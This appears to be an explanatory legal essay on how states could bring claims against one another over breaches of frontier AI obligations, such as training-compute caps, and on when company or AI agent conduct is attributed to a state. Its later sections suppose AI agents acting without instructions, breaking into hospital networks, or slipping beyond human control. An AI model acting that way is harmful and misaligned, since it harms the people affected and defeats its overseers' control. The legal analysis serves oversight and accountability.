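# Enforcing international obligations on frontier AI through claims between states

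## What it means for one state to hold another responsible

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has breached an obligation, what that state then owes, and which other states may demand it. The same general rules apply to every kind of obligation, from a trade treaty to a ban on chemical weapons, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

Lawyers distinguish primary rules from secondary ones. A primary rule contains the duty itself, such as a limit on the number of missiles a state may keep. Secondary rules determine whether the state has breached that duty and what follows if it has. The law of state responsibility consists only of secondary rules, so a state can be held responsible only if a primary rule binds it. The secondary rules do not mention artificial intelligence, but if states accept a binding obligation on frontier AI (the most capable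 general-purpose AI systems at a given time), these rules will apply to it just as they would to a missile limit.

The case for involving states is that AI crosses borders. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, argued that harmful AI systems will not stay inside one jurisdiction, and that "red lines" against the worst of them, such as AI that nobody can contain, need global coordination. He proposed a new international agency modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. Claims between states are an older and more modest tool. In principle, they need only an obligation and a state willing to complain that another has broken it, with no new institution.

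### The Articles on State Responsibility

The usual reference for these rules is the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted the 59 articles in August 2001. The drafting took nearly forty years under five successive rapporteurs, as the last of them, Crawford, recounts in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*. The Commission published the articles with an explanation of each, and lawyers rely on these explanations almost as much as on the text.

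The Articles are not a treaty. The Commission's earlier draft on the law of treaties became the Vienna Convention of 1969, but the General Assembly only commended the 2001 text to governments and left open whether it would become a treaty. Any force the Articles have comes from customary law, the practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required, which binds them even if they have signed nothing. Iwasawa (2023), in *Various Means of Enforcement in International Law*, writes as a judge of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. He says the Articles do not bind as such, though many of their provisions reflect custom. The Commission meant partly to record existing law and partly to develop it, so a government facing a claim can still dispute that a particular article is law.

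The Articles are also mostly default rules. According to the general commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), states creating an obligation may specify that its breach has only certain consequences, and so exclude the ordinary rules. States drafting an AI treaty could therefore write their own procedure and penalties, and the Articles would fill any gaps.

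### An invented case: State A and State B

Suppose that a group of states, including State A and State B, has concluded a treaty that caps the training of any AI model at 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs). The total number of operations used in training, the process of building a model from data, is a rough measure of the size of the effort. A company in State B secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the cap. State A learns of this from its intelligence services.

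The treaty is in force for both states. It is still open whether State B's government knew, whether the model has hurt anyone, and whether the treaty contains a clause about courts. Each of these questions matters at some stage of a claim.

### Attribution and breach

Under article 2, a wrongful act has two elements: the conduct must be attributable to the state under international law, and it must breach one of the state's obligations.

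Attribution is needed because a state can act only through people, so the law must determine whose conduct counts as the state's. The conduct of ministries, courts, soldiers and regulators does. A private company's conduct ordinarily does not, but it can in special circumstances, such as when the state directs or controls it.

Breach means that the conduct falls short of what the obligation requires, at a time when the obligation binds the state. Newcomers tend to expect further conditions here, and the International Law Commission went through the likely ones:

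- **Damage.** There is no general requirement of it. A state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches the treaty by not enacting it, and the other parties need not point to any loss.
- **Intention.** A state need not have meant harm, unless the obligation itself has a mental element, as the ban on genocide does.
- **A positive act.** Doing nothing can be enough. In the *Corfu Channel* case the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and failed to warn other states.

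A state also cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of an international obligation. When Germany refused the steamship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal, it relied on its neutrality orders. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled that such orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. By the same reasoning, State B could not defend itself by arguing that the training run was legal under its own statutes, or that its constitution keeps inspectors out of private data centres.

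In the invented case, it seems easier to show that the company exceeded the cap than to establish whose duty the cap is. If the treaty forbids each *party* to train above 10^25 FLOP, State A has to show that the company's conduct counts as State B's. If instead each party must *prevent* such training on its territory, State A can point to what State B's regulators did or failed to do, which is plainly the state's own conduct. Whether State B had to guarantee the result or only take reasonable measures then depends on the treaty's wording, because the Articles have no general standard of fault. Under article 14, a duty to prevent an event is breached only when the event occurs. Lax oversight alone would therefore not breach that duty until a run passed the cap, though it could breach a separate duty to supervise if the treaty contained one.

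A state that has done all this may still have a defence. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the official text of the Articles, lists six: the other state's consent, self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts in response to an earlier wrong), force majeure, distress and necessity. Force majeure requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. A government's ignorance of what a company was doing would be hard to fit under this definition. Distress applies when an official has no other reasonable way to save lives in his or her care. State B would probably plead necessity, perhaps arguing that it feared a rival's AI and had to keep up. It would have to show that breaking the cap was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent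 peril, and that doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other parties. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the treaty excludes that defence. None of the six defences excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which states may not depart, such as the ban on genocide. Even a successful defence lasts only as long as the circumstance that justifies it, and the state may still have to compensate for material loss.

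### From breach to claim

A state is responsible from the moment it breaches an obligation, even without a complaint or judgment. To act on that responsibility, another state must invoke it by formally claiming that the first state is responsible. The claimant must itself be entitled to do this, either because the breach infringed its rights or because it shares a legal interest in the obligation.

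Under article 43 of the United Nations text, an injured state that wants to hold another responsible must first notify that state of its claim. It may also specify what the other state should do to end any continuing wrongful act and what form reparation should take. State A would address State B's government, not the company. It would identify the training run and the treaty provision, and it might demand that State B halt the run, if it is still under way, and promise that nothing like it will happen again.

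State A does not have to go through State B's courts before making its claim. That requirement, the exhaustion of local remedies, applies when a state brings a claim over an injury to one of its nationals, whereas State A would be asserting its own right under the treaty. Delay is a greater risk. The Articles set no deadline, but a state loses its claim if it waives it or if its conduct amounts to acquiescence in the claim's lapse. If State A withheld its intelligence for years to protect the source, State B could argue that State A had acquiesced, though that argument might fail.

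Next the two governments negotiate, which Iwasawa calls the most fundamental means of settling disputes in international law. State B might deny the run, open its records, or admit the breach and settle, and the claim could end there. The Articles do not generally require negotiation before a state brings a claim, but a state that plans countermeasures must normally offer to negotiate.

If the talks fail, the states can bring in a third party. Mediation, inquiry (fact-finding by an outside body) and conciliation produce non-binding proposals or findings, while arbitrators and courts apply the law and issue binding decisions. Iwasawa rejects ranking courts above the other methods. Adjudication suits a dispute over how existing law applies, but it may not suit one in which a party wants the law changed. This distinction could matter a good deal for a compute cap. Suppose State B replies that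 10^25 FLOP has become the wrong number, because developers now get dangerous capabilities from smaller runs and harmless models from larger ones. State B would then be arguing for an amendment to the treaty, and a court asked to apply the cap would have to use the existing number.

Going to court also depends on consent. A domestic court can summon an unwilling defendant, but no international court can hear a case against a state without that state's consent. A state can consent in advance, typically through a dispute clause in the treaty, or after a dispute has begun, by agreeing to submit that one case. If the invented treaty has a suitable clause, State A can file alone. If it does not, State B can decline without committing a breach by doing so. State B would still be responsible, but State A would have no court that could establish it.

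### Three things a claim is not

**A lawsuit against an AI company.** A person harmed by a model may sue its developer in a domestic court, under domestic law, without the consent of the developer's home state. The Articles deal only with the responsibility of states, so a company can be liable when its home state has breached nothing, or escape liability for a run that puts the state in breach. In a hybrid kind of suit, individuals sue a foreign state in a domestic court for violating international law. Iwasawa notes that human rights cases of this kind flourished in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, until the Supreme Court curtailed them. These suits are not claims between states either, because the victims bring them.

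**Liability for lawful activity that does harm.** States sometimes owe money for lawful acts. The International Law Commission gives the example of compensation for property taken for a public purpose. That debt comes from a primary rule, and responsibility arises only if the state fails to pay. So if a company in State B trained a model at half the cap and the model then caused great damage in State A, the cap would give State A no claim. State A would need to show that State B had broken some other obligation, or rely on a treaty that requires State B to pay for such damage regardless of fault.

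**Political condemnation.** Governments often accuse each other of breaking treaties, and most of these accusations have no formal legal effect. According to the International Law Commission, a state does not invoke another's responsibility merely by criticising a breach, calling for compliance, protesting or reserving its rights. Any state may do those things without showing a special interest. Invocation requires a more specific step, such as claiming compensation, applying to a tribunal or taking countermeasures. For example, State A is only protesting if its foreign minister tells reporters that State B has cheated on the cap. It invokes State B's responsibility if it sends State B a note that identifies the breach and claims reparation.

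## Which obligations on frontier AI a state could breach

In its note to State B, State A has to name the obligation that State B broke. This is simple in the invented case because the treaty contains a cap, but no real treaty in force limits the training of AI models. A claimant would have to rely on a signed convention that has not yet taken effect, or on customary rules that developed in disputes over smelters and rivers. The only other texts are political declarations and drafts by private authors.

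### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to an existing AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature by European and some non-European states in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Under article 1, each party must adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to carry out the convention, and must do more where harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law is more likely or more severe.

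Article 16 comes closest to addressing concerns about frontier AI. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, including a requirement to test them before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not have to ban any of them.

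The drafters deliberately left the word "appropriate" broad. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention says that a party may rely on laws it already had, and that administrative and even voluntary measures can be enough for private companies. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but State B's lawyers would certainly quote it. One passage helps a claimant, because it says that states may choose how to meet their human rights obligations but the result has to conform to them. However, the drafters also disclaim any intention to create new human rights obligations, so a claimant who relied on this passage would in substance be claiming under an older human rights treaty.

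For frontier AI, the convention's exemptions matter more than its duties. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though other international law still applies to those activities. The convention does not cover national defence. The research exemption alone would probably cover State B's secret run of 10^26 FLOP, since the company has released nothing. If the army had commissioned the run, the defence exemption would also cover it.

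SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether anyone could enforce them. She gave the national security exemption as an example. The research exemption seems to be a larger gap for frontier AI, because a developer does most of the training before anyone else can use the model.

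Companies also fall under a looser rule than public bodies. A party must "address" the risks from private AI activity, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, reproduces three of these declarations. The European Union will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act, and Norway will also apply them. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify any. A claimant against Ukraine would therefore first have to argue about what Ukraine had promised, without the detailed regulation it could point to in a claim against the Union.

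The convention does not bind any state yet. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. As of 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so no state could breach it in 2026. Until it enters into force, a signatory has only the limited duty under the law of treaties not to defeat the convention's object and purpose.

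Once the convention is in force, the easiest breaches to show will be administrative. Each party must file its declaration on private companies, report to the other parties within two years and set up an independent oversight body. A party that sends no report can hardly argue that failing to report was appropriate, but the other parties could not sue it under the convention, which gives no court jurisdiction.

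### Harm that crosses a border

Customary law has long barred states from letting their territory become a source of serious harm to other states. The usual starting point is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let it be used, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct.

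In *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice stated the broader rule that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), where Argentina complained about mills on the Uruguayan bank of a shared river, the court described the duty as one of due diligence, meaning reasonable care rather than a guaranteed result. A state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée cites *Pulp Mills* alongside a 2015 judgment between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, in which the court considered whether a state had assessed the risk before it started building.

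Suppose AI agents on rented servers in State B break into hospital networks in State A, and State B's regulator has known for weeks and done nothing. This is fairly close to *Corfu Channel*. But the court in that case refused to infer knowledge just from a state's control of its territory, so State A would need evidence of what the regulator knew. State B could also reply that most of the later cases concern pollution, and that governments have hesitated to accept the same duty for computer networks. In 2015, a United Nations group of governmental experts wrote that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace, but listed this as a voluntary norm.

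A claim over the secret training run would be harder still, because nothing would yet have crossed the border. The court's advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, on what states must do to protect the climate, gives a claimant some help. An advisory opinion is a formal answer to a legal question, in this case one from the General Assembly. Such opinions do not bind states, but courts and governments treat them as weighty statements of the law. This one was unanimous, which the American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes has happened only five times with advisory opinions in the court's nearly eighty years.

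The court found that the duty to prevent harm covers the climate, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. Several states had argued that it did not, because climate damage is cumulative and global and does not pass from one neighbour to another. The court also found that the duty begins once there is "a risk of significant harm to the environment", so a state cannot wait for the damage before it acts. According to a summary by UCLouvain, a Belgian university, the court treated prevention and cooperation as customary duties owed to all states, and held that a breach can give rise to reparation.

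The opinion also concludes that a state may be in breach if it regulates private actors inadequately, a point highlighted in the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025). The wrong is then the government's own failure to regulate, as it would be under a duty to prevent in the invented treaty. That approach would suit frontier AI, where private companies build most models.

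How much care a state owes also varies. In a passage that ASIL quotes, the court ties the diligence required under the Paris climate agreement to each party's "respective capabilities". If the same standard applied to AI, a state that hosts the leading developers and data centres would owe more care than a state with neither.

But the court could give "due diligence" some content on climate because governments had already agreed on a temperature goal and a United Nations panel had spent decades assessing the science. Frontier AI has no comparable goal or scientific assessment. If State A claimed that State B took too little care, it would struggle to say how much would have been enough.

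### The argument from precaution

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that researchers have not agreed on how probable extinction is, and rest their argument on the weaker premise that the probability is not zero. To support taking the risk seriously, they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

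Their main legal premise is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventing harm that could be serious and irreversible. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, which would make it binding on every state without a treaty. They combine it with the right to life. Human rights law requires governments to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it, and if uncertainty is no excuse for delay, the duty to protect life extends to threats whose likelihood is unknown. They conclude that states must regulate the development of AI.

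The first premise is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle is still debated, and international courts have been cautious about it. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that precaution shifted the burden of proof onto Uruguay. The International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between the two states, but did not reverse the burden of proof. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further and treated precaution as part of due diligence wherever there are plausible indications of risk, though it saw only a trend towards making precaution customary law.

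That seabed opinion suggests a more modest argument that seems stronger than the original. State A could argue that State B already owes due diligence to prevent serious cross-border harm, and that this means not ignoring plausible warnings just because experts disagree. State A would still have to persuade a court that the duty covers AI, but it would not have to establish the contested claim that precaution is a free-standing principle.

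Claims based on the right to life face their own difficulties. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, interprets the treaty as requiring states to protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. Whether extinction by AI is reasonably foreseeable is roughly what experts disagree about. A state also owes the treaty's duties mainly to people within its own territory and jurisdiction, so the treaty is an awkward basis for State A to complain about danger to its own population. China, home to several leading AI developers, has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

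Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate without settling what the regulation must contain. Druzin and colleagues find existing efforts inadequate: President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, and the European Union's AI Act does not directly address extinction, although it requires that people be able to stop certain systems safely. If even the AI Act falls short, almost every state was in breach when Druzin and colleagues wrote, including any state that might want to bring a claim.

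Widespread inaction does not refute the argument, since many states can break the same rule at once. But it is evidence that governments do not think they have this duty, which counts against any claim that the duty is already customary law. A general principle of law depends less directly on state practice, which may be why the argument relies on one. For now, the argument would probably be most useful against a government that had ignored clear warnings and adopted no safeguards. It would be unlikely to succeed against a government with a weak AI statute.

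### What the draft treaties would prohibit

Some authors who want firmer obligations have drafted treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a detailed one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The drafters write that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are best guesses. No state has accepted the text, so no state can breach it, but it shows what a more precise obligation might look like.

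Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence and requires it to prevent anyone else from doing so within its jurisdiction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity. A court could hardly test whether a given model meets that definition, and trying could be dangerous. Under the draft, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits in article IV is therefore presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. Those limits are numerical, and a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, would administer them.

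| Size of the run | What a party must do under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing; no report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report the run before it starts, hand over the training code and give the agency supervised access to the data; if the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Neither conduct the run nor permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct it |

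A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its initial training. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so a developer could not train an old model further under the higher limit. The agency's executive council could authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

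The draft also counts either the total number of arithmetic operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't lower the figure by claiming that low-precision operations should count for less.

A separate rule requires parties to place any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, in a facility declared to the agency. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A government that leaves a larger cluster undeclared is in breach regardless of what the cluster has been used for.

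For State A, the most important words in article IV are those that say who is bound by the cap. Each party promises not to conduct training runs above the limit, and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. If a company trained in secret, State B could argue only that it never "permitted" the run, because a state cannot permit what it does not know about. State A would answer that article I requires parties to "prohibit and prevent" such development. "Prevent" sounds more like a promise of a result than "not permit" does, but the two articles do not quite match, and a final treaty should make clear whether ignorance is a defence.

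A claimant would also have to show which threshold was in force on the day of the run, because the agency's director-general could change a threshold immediately in urgent cases. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it.

The conditional AI safety treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would prohibit less, because its compute threshold triggers oversight instead of a ban. For models above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. A state could then breach the treaty by letting a company skip the audit or continue training after an order to pause. The institutes would already have made the difficult judgement about danger,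 so a court would mostly have to decide whether the state had complied with their decision.

### Texts that create no legal duty

Governments have produced far more political text about frontier AI than law. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to work together on these risks, but no signatory accepted a limit that another could enforce. The Council of Europe convention's drafters list the declaration among the political texts that influenced their negotiations.

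Whether the political texts of 2026 legally bind a state depends on what they commit it to do, and towards whom, not on their titles. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain, were a binding agreement because they recorded commitments the two governments had accepted.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence clearly fails that test. President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, is voluntary. More fundamentally, no other state is a party to it, so China or France would have no right under it to complain if a company ignored it.

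After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's own statement called the arrangement an AI dialogue. If the two governments accepted a duty, it looks like a duty to talk, and neither announcement limits what either side may train.

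Appeals by individual leaders, such as the call on AI by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, carry even less legal weight for other governments. A leader can sometimes bind their own state by making a public promise they intend to be binding, but cannot bind other states by urging them to act.

These texts could still matter as evidence. A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration would find it awkward to tell a court that it could not have foreseen serious harm from frontier AI. That would help a claimant relying on due diligence, because the care a state owes depends partly on what it knew.

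### Why a number is easier to litigate

*Pulp Mills* also shows that a claim can succeed on precise duties and fail on vague ones. The treaty between Argentina and Uruguay required each state to notify the other, through a joint river commission, before authorising works that might affect the river. It also required each to prevent pollution by adopting "appropriate rules and measures", nearly the same words as in the Council of Europe convention. The court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached the notification duties, and by eleven to three that it had not breached the duties on pollution or the other substantive duties. In its 2015 judgment on Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court similarly found that Costa Rica had failed to assess the environmental impact of its road along the border river before building it, but that Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant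 harm.

Before a court can decide whether measures were appropriate, it has to construct a standard from what the government knew, what resources it had, what comparable governments were doing and what experts recommended at the time. State B can contest each point, and it can usually show that it took some measures. With frontier AI, the standard may also change between the training run and the hearing, because the technology and expert opinion change quickly.

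The court has far less to decide under a cap. It has to find that the run took place, count the operations by the treaty's method and compare the total with the limit in force. If the treaty makes the state responsible for exceeding the limit, the court need not decide whether the model was dangerous or whether State B's regulators acted reasonably.

The count does not have to be exact either. Suppose State A can show that the company ran 20,000 H100 chips for 150 days. The MIRI draft's figure for that chip gives a maximum total of about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips never run at full capacity for months, so the two sides will argue about utilisation. At 40 per cent, the total is about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the invented treaty's cap of 10^25. To get below the cap, State B would have to claim that the chips ran at under 4 per cent of capacity, which no company would pay for. If the run were only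 slightly over the cap, however, an ordinary disagreement about utilisation could decide the case.

A cap on training runs could miss some dangerous models, though. The If Anyone Builds It draft defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters, the internal values that determine how it behaves. That definition excludes computation used to run a finished model, even if letting the model work for longer makes it much more capable. State A might therefore have an easy claim over a large but harmless training run, but no claim under the cap over a smaller model that State B had made dangerous by giving it more computing power to run on.

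## When the conduct of a company or an AI agent counts against a state

In the hypothetical case, a company built the model that broke the cap, and State B's government may have had nothing to do with it. If the cap binds only the parties themselves, State A's claim depends on attribution, meaning that the company's conduct must count as State B's. The Articles on State Responsibility attribute private conduct to a state only in a narrow set of situations. This limits claims over frontier AI, because companies build most of it.

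### From the company to the government

Under article 4, anything a state organ such as a ministry does in its official capacity is the state's act, whatever the organ's rank or region. If State B's defence ministry had trained the model in its own data centre, attribution would be straightforward for State A. State ownership does not turn a company into an organ. The International Law Commission presumes in its commentary that a state-owned company is separate from the state, although tribunals have attributed such a company's conduct to the state where the state used its ownership to achieve a particular result.

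Article 5 covers bodies outside the government to which the law has given some governmental power. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. Its policing counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not. If State B's law let an AI company decide visa applications, a wrongful refusal by the company's system would count as State B's act. Training the company's next model would not, because that is ordinary commercial work.

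Under article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on control is *Nicaragua* (1986), which concerned the contras, US-backed rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held that the contras' abuses were not attributable to the United States just because it had financed, organised and equipped them, selected targets and planned their operation as a whole. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" over the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission adopted the stricter test.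 The International Court of Justice reaffirmed that test in 2007.

By that standard, the training run would still count as private even if State B subsidised the company, reserved chips for it and promised to buy the finished model. A direct order to carry out the run would be enough to attribute it to State B, and State A would not also need to prove control. But according to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully. So if State B ordered a model below the cap and the company exceeded it, a claim based on those instructions would probably fail.

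The court in *Nicaragua* still held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, because that support was an unlawful intervention. State B's subsidies could likewise breach an AI treaty directly if the treaty also forbade parties to help anyone exceed the cap.

Finally, under article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct after the event if, and to the extent that, it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. In November 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not treat the original seizure as Iran's act, but it held that the continuing occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to prolong it. In the invented case, State B would not adopt the training run by congratulating the company. It might well do so if it took over the model,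 gave it to the army and announced that the run had served the nation.

### When the government let it happen

A claimant that cannot attribute the company's conduct to the state can still complain about the government's own conduct. In the Tehran case, Iran was in breach from the first day because it had failed to protect the embassy. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, decided in 2007, the court could not attribute the massacre at Srebrenica to Serbia, which had neither ordered it nor effectively controlled the Bosnian Serb forces that carried it out. The court still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over those forces, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and had not shown that it took any action.

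State A would therefore plead that the run was State B's and that, if it was not, State B failed to stop it. The second claim needs a duty to prevent, either in the treaty or in the customary rule on cross-border harm, and usually proof of what the government knew or should have known. Carelessness in supervising a company is also a less serious charge than secretly breaking the cap, and State B might even prefer to admit to carelessness.

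Drafters can avoid much of this by writing their own attribution rule. Under article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out, and must authorise and continually supervise the private activities. Many international lawyers think this makes a private launch company's conduct count as its state's, though some see only a strict duty to supervise. A similar article in an AI treaty would spare State A the inquiry into instructions and control. But governments accepted the space rule when they did almost all the launching themselves, and a government that hosts many private AI developers would have more to lose from such a rule.

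### AI agents that act without instructions

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, without a person approving each one. Recent legal writing mostly holds that someone is responsible when a state's own AI agent does something nobody asked for, but the reasons given differ.

Nayak and colleagues think that an AI system's autonomy doesn't affect whether its conduct counts against a state. If a military cyber command deploys the system, article 4 applies because the command is an organ of the state, whether a human or a machine performed the act. Article 7 supports this view, since it makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. On this view, autonomy is a problem only for criminal law, because there may be no individual with a guilty mind.

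Other international lawyers object that the Articles speak of persons, and that a state can act only through human beings. If no human act or omission contributed to the breach, there is nothing to attribute. They then look for the relevant human somewhere other than at the controls:

- When a soldier uses image recognition as an aid and can also see the target, the soldier's conduct counts.
- When an air defence system fires automatically, the relevant conduct belongs to those who switched it on and set its limits, since an operator with seconds to abort has little real influence.
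- When software recommends targets faster than anyone can check them, the operator's approval may be a formality, and the decision to adopt the system is the better basis.
- A future system beyond human control might break the link to any human. A court could then treat the system itself as an agent of the state, but that would suggest that machines have some legal standing of their own.

For today's systems, the state is responsible under both views. Under the first, State A has to show only whose system it was, while under the second it has to show that an official's decision helped to cause the breach. The first seems closer to how the Articles work, because an organ's conduct naturally includes what it does with its equipment. The second is more useful when State A wants to show that the government was at fault.

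A state could still plead force majeure, arguing that the agent's behaviour was an unforeseen event beyond the state's control. Under article 23, that defence fails if the state's own conduct brought about the situation or if the state assumed the risk. A government that deployed an agent it knew to be unpredictable would find it hard to avoid either exception.

The focus on earlier decisions also suggests that a breach can occur before anyone uses the system. Developing or buying software is itself state conduct, and responsibility does not generally require damage. If an obligation applies at the design stage, a state breaches it by building a system that cannot comply. A government also cannot avoid responsibility by declining to ask its supplier questions. The clearest duty of this kind is in article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires parties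 to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon under it, so other states would struggle to tell who has complied. No equivalent review duty covers civilian models, so the argument is much weaker for them.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper about agents built to refuse instructions that would breach a chosen treaty, takes a middle position. It argues that the actions of such agents should count as those of the state that deploys them, under an "evolutive" reading of the Articles, which lets the meaning of old terms develop with circumstances. It rejects legal personality for the agents as superfluous and potentially counterproductive. If Nayak and colleagues are right about article 4, agents run by state organs need no new reading. An express clause would be safer than either interpretation, and the paper suggests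 that states could clarify the point in their treaties. It covers only agents that states deploy, not private companies' agents, which have caused the publicly known incidents so far.

Nayak and colleagues have drafted such a clause for cyber weapons. A state that authorises an autonomous system would be responsible for harm the system causes within the limits of its authorisation, even if no human chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility only by proving both that its human control over the system exceeded a threshold at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters.

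The paper scores human control as a weighted average of five marks between 0 and 1: how well the state understands the system (weight 0.25), can predict it (0.25) and can override it (0.30), how much time it has to intervene (0.10), and how well it can audit the system afterwards (0.10). To use the defence, the state must meet a threshold that rises with the probability *p* that the target is civilian. At the paper's chosen settings, the threshold is 0.7*p* + 0.28, or 0.98 for a target that is certainly civilian, such as a hospital. Even the paper's imaginary well-governed system scores only 0.91, so a state whose system attacked a hospital could hardly use the defence. The paper presents the weights as illustrative, and no court has adopted them.

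The other half of the clause is a problem because it limits coverage to harm within the authorisation. That could exclude an agent that departs from its programming, which is the case that most needs a rule. State B's lawyers would argue that the treaty had replaced article 7 with a more lenient rule.

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same authors, separate three levels of attribution for cyber operations by AI. They tested the levels on known attacks, two of which show how much the levels can differ.

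| Level | What it requires | Result in a known case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Forensic evidence that the state's system carried out the operation | Met for Russia in NotPetya (2017), malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage |
| Operational | A record showing which unit or commander configured and activated the system | Not met for Stuxnet (2010), a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, because no authorisation record is public |
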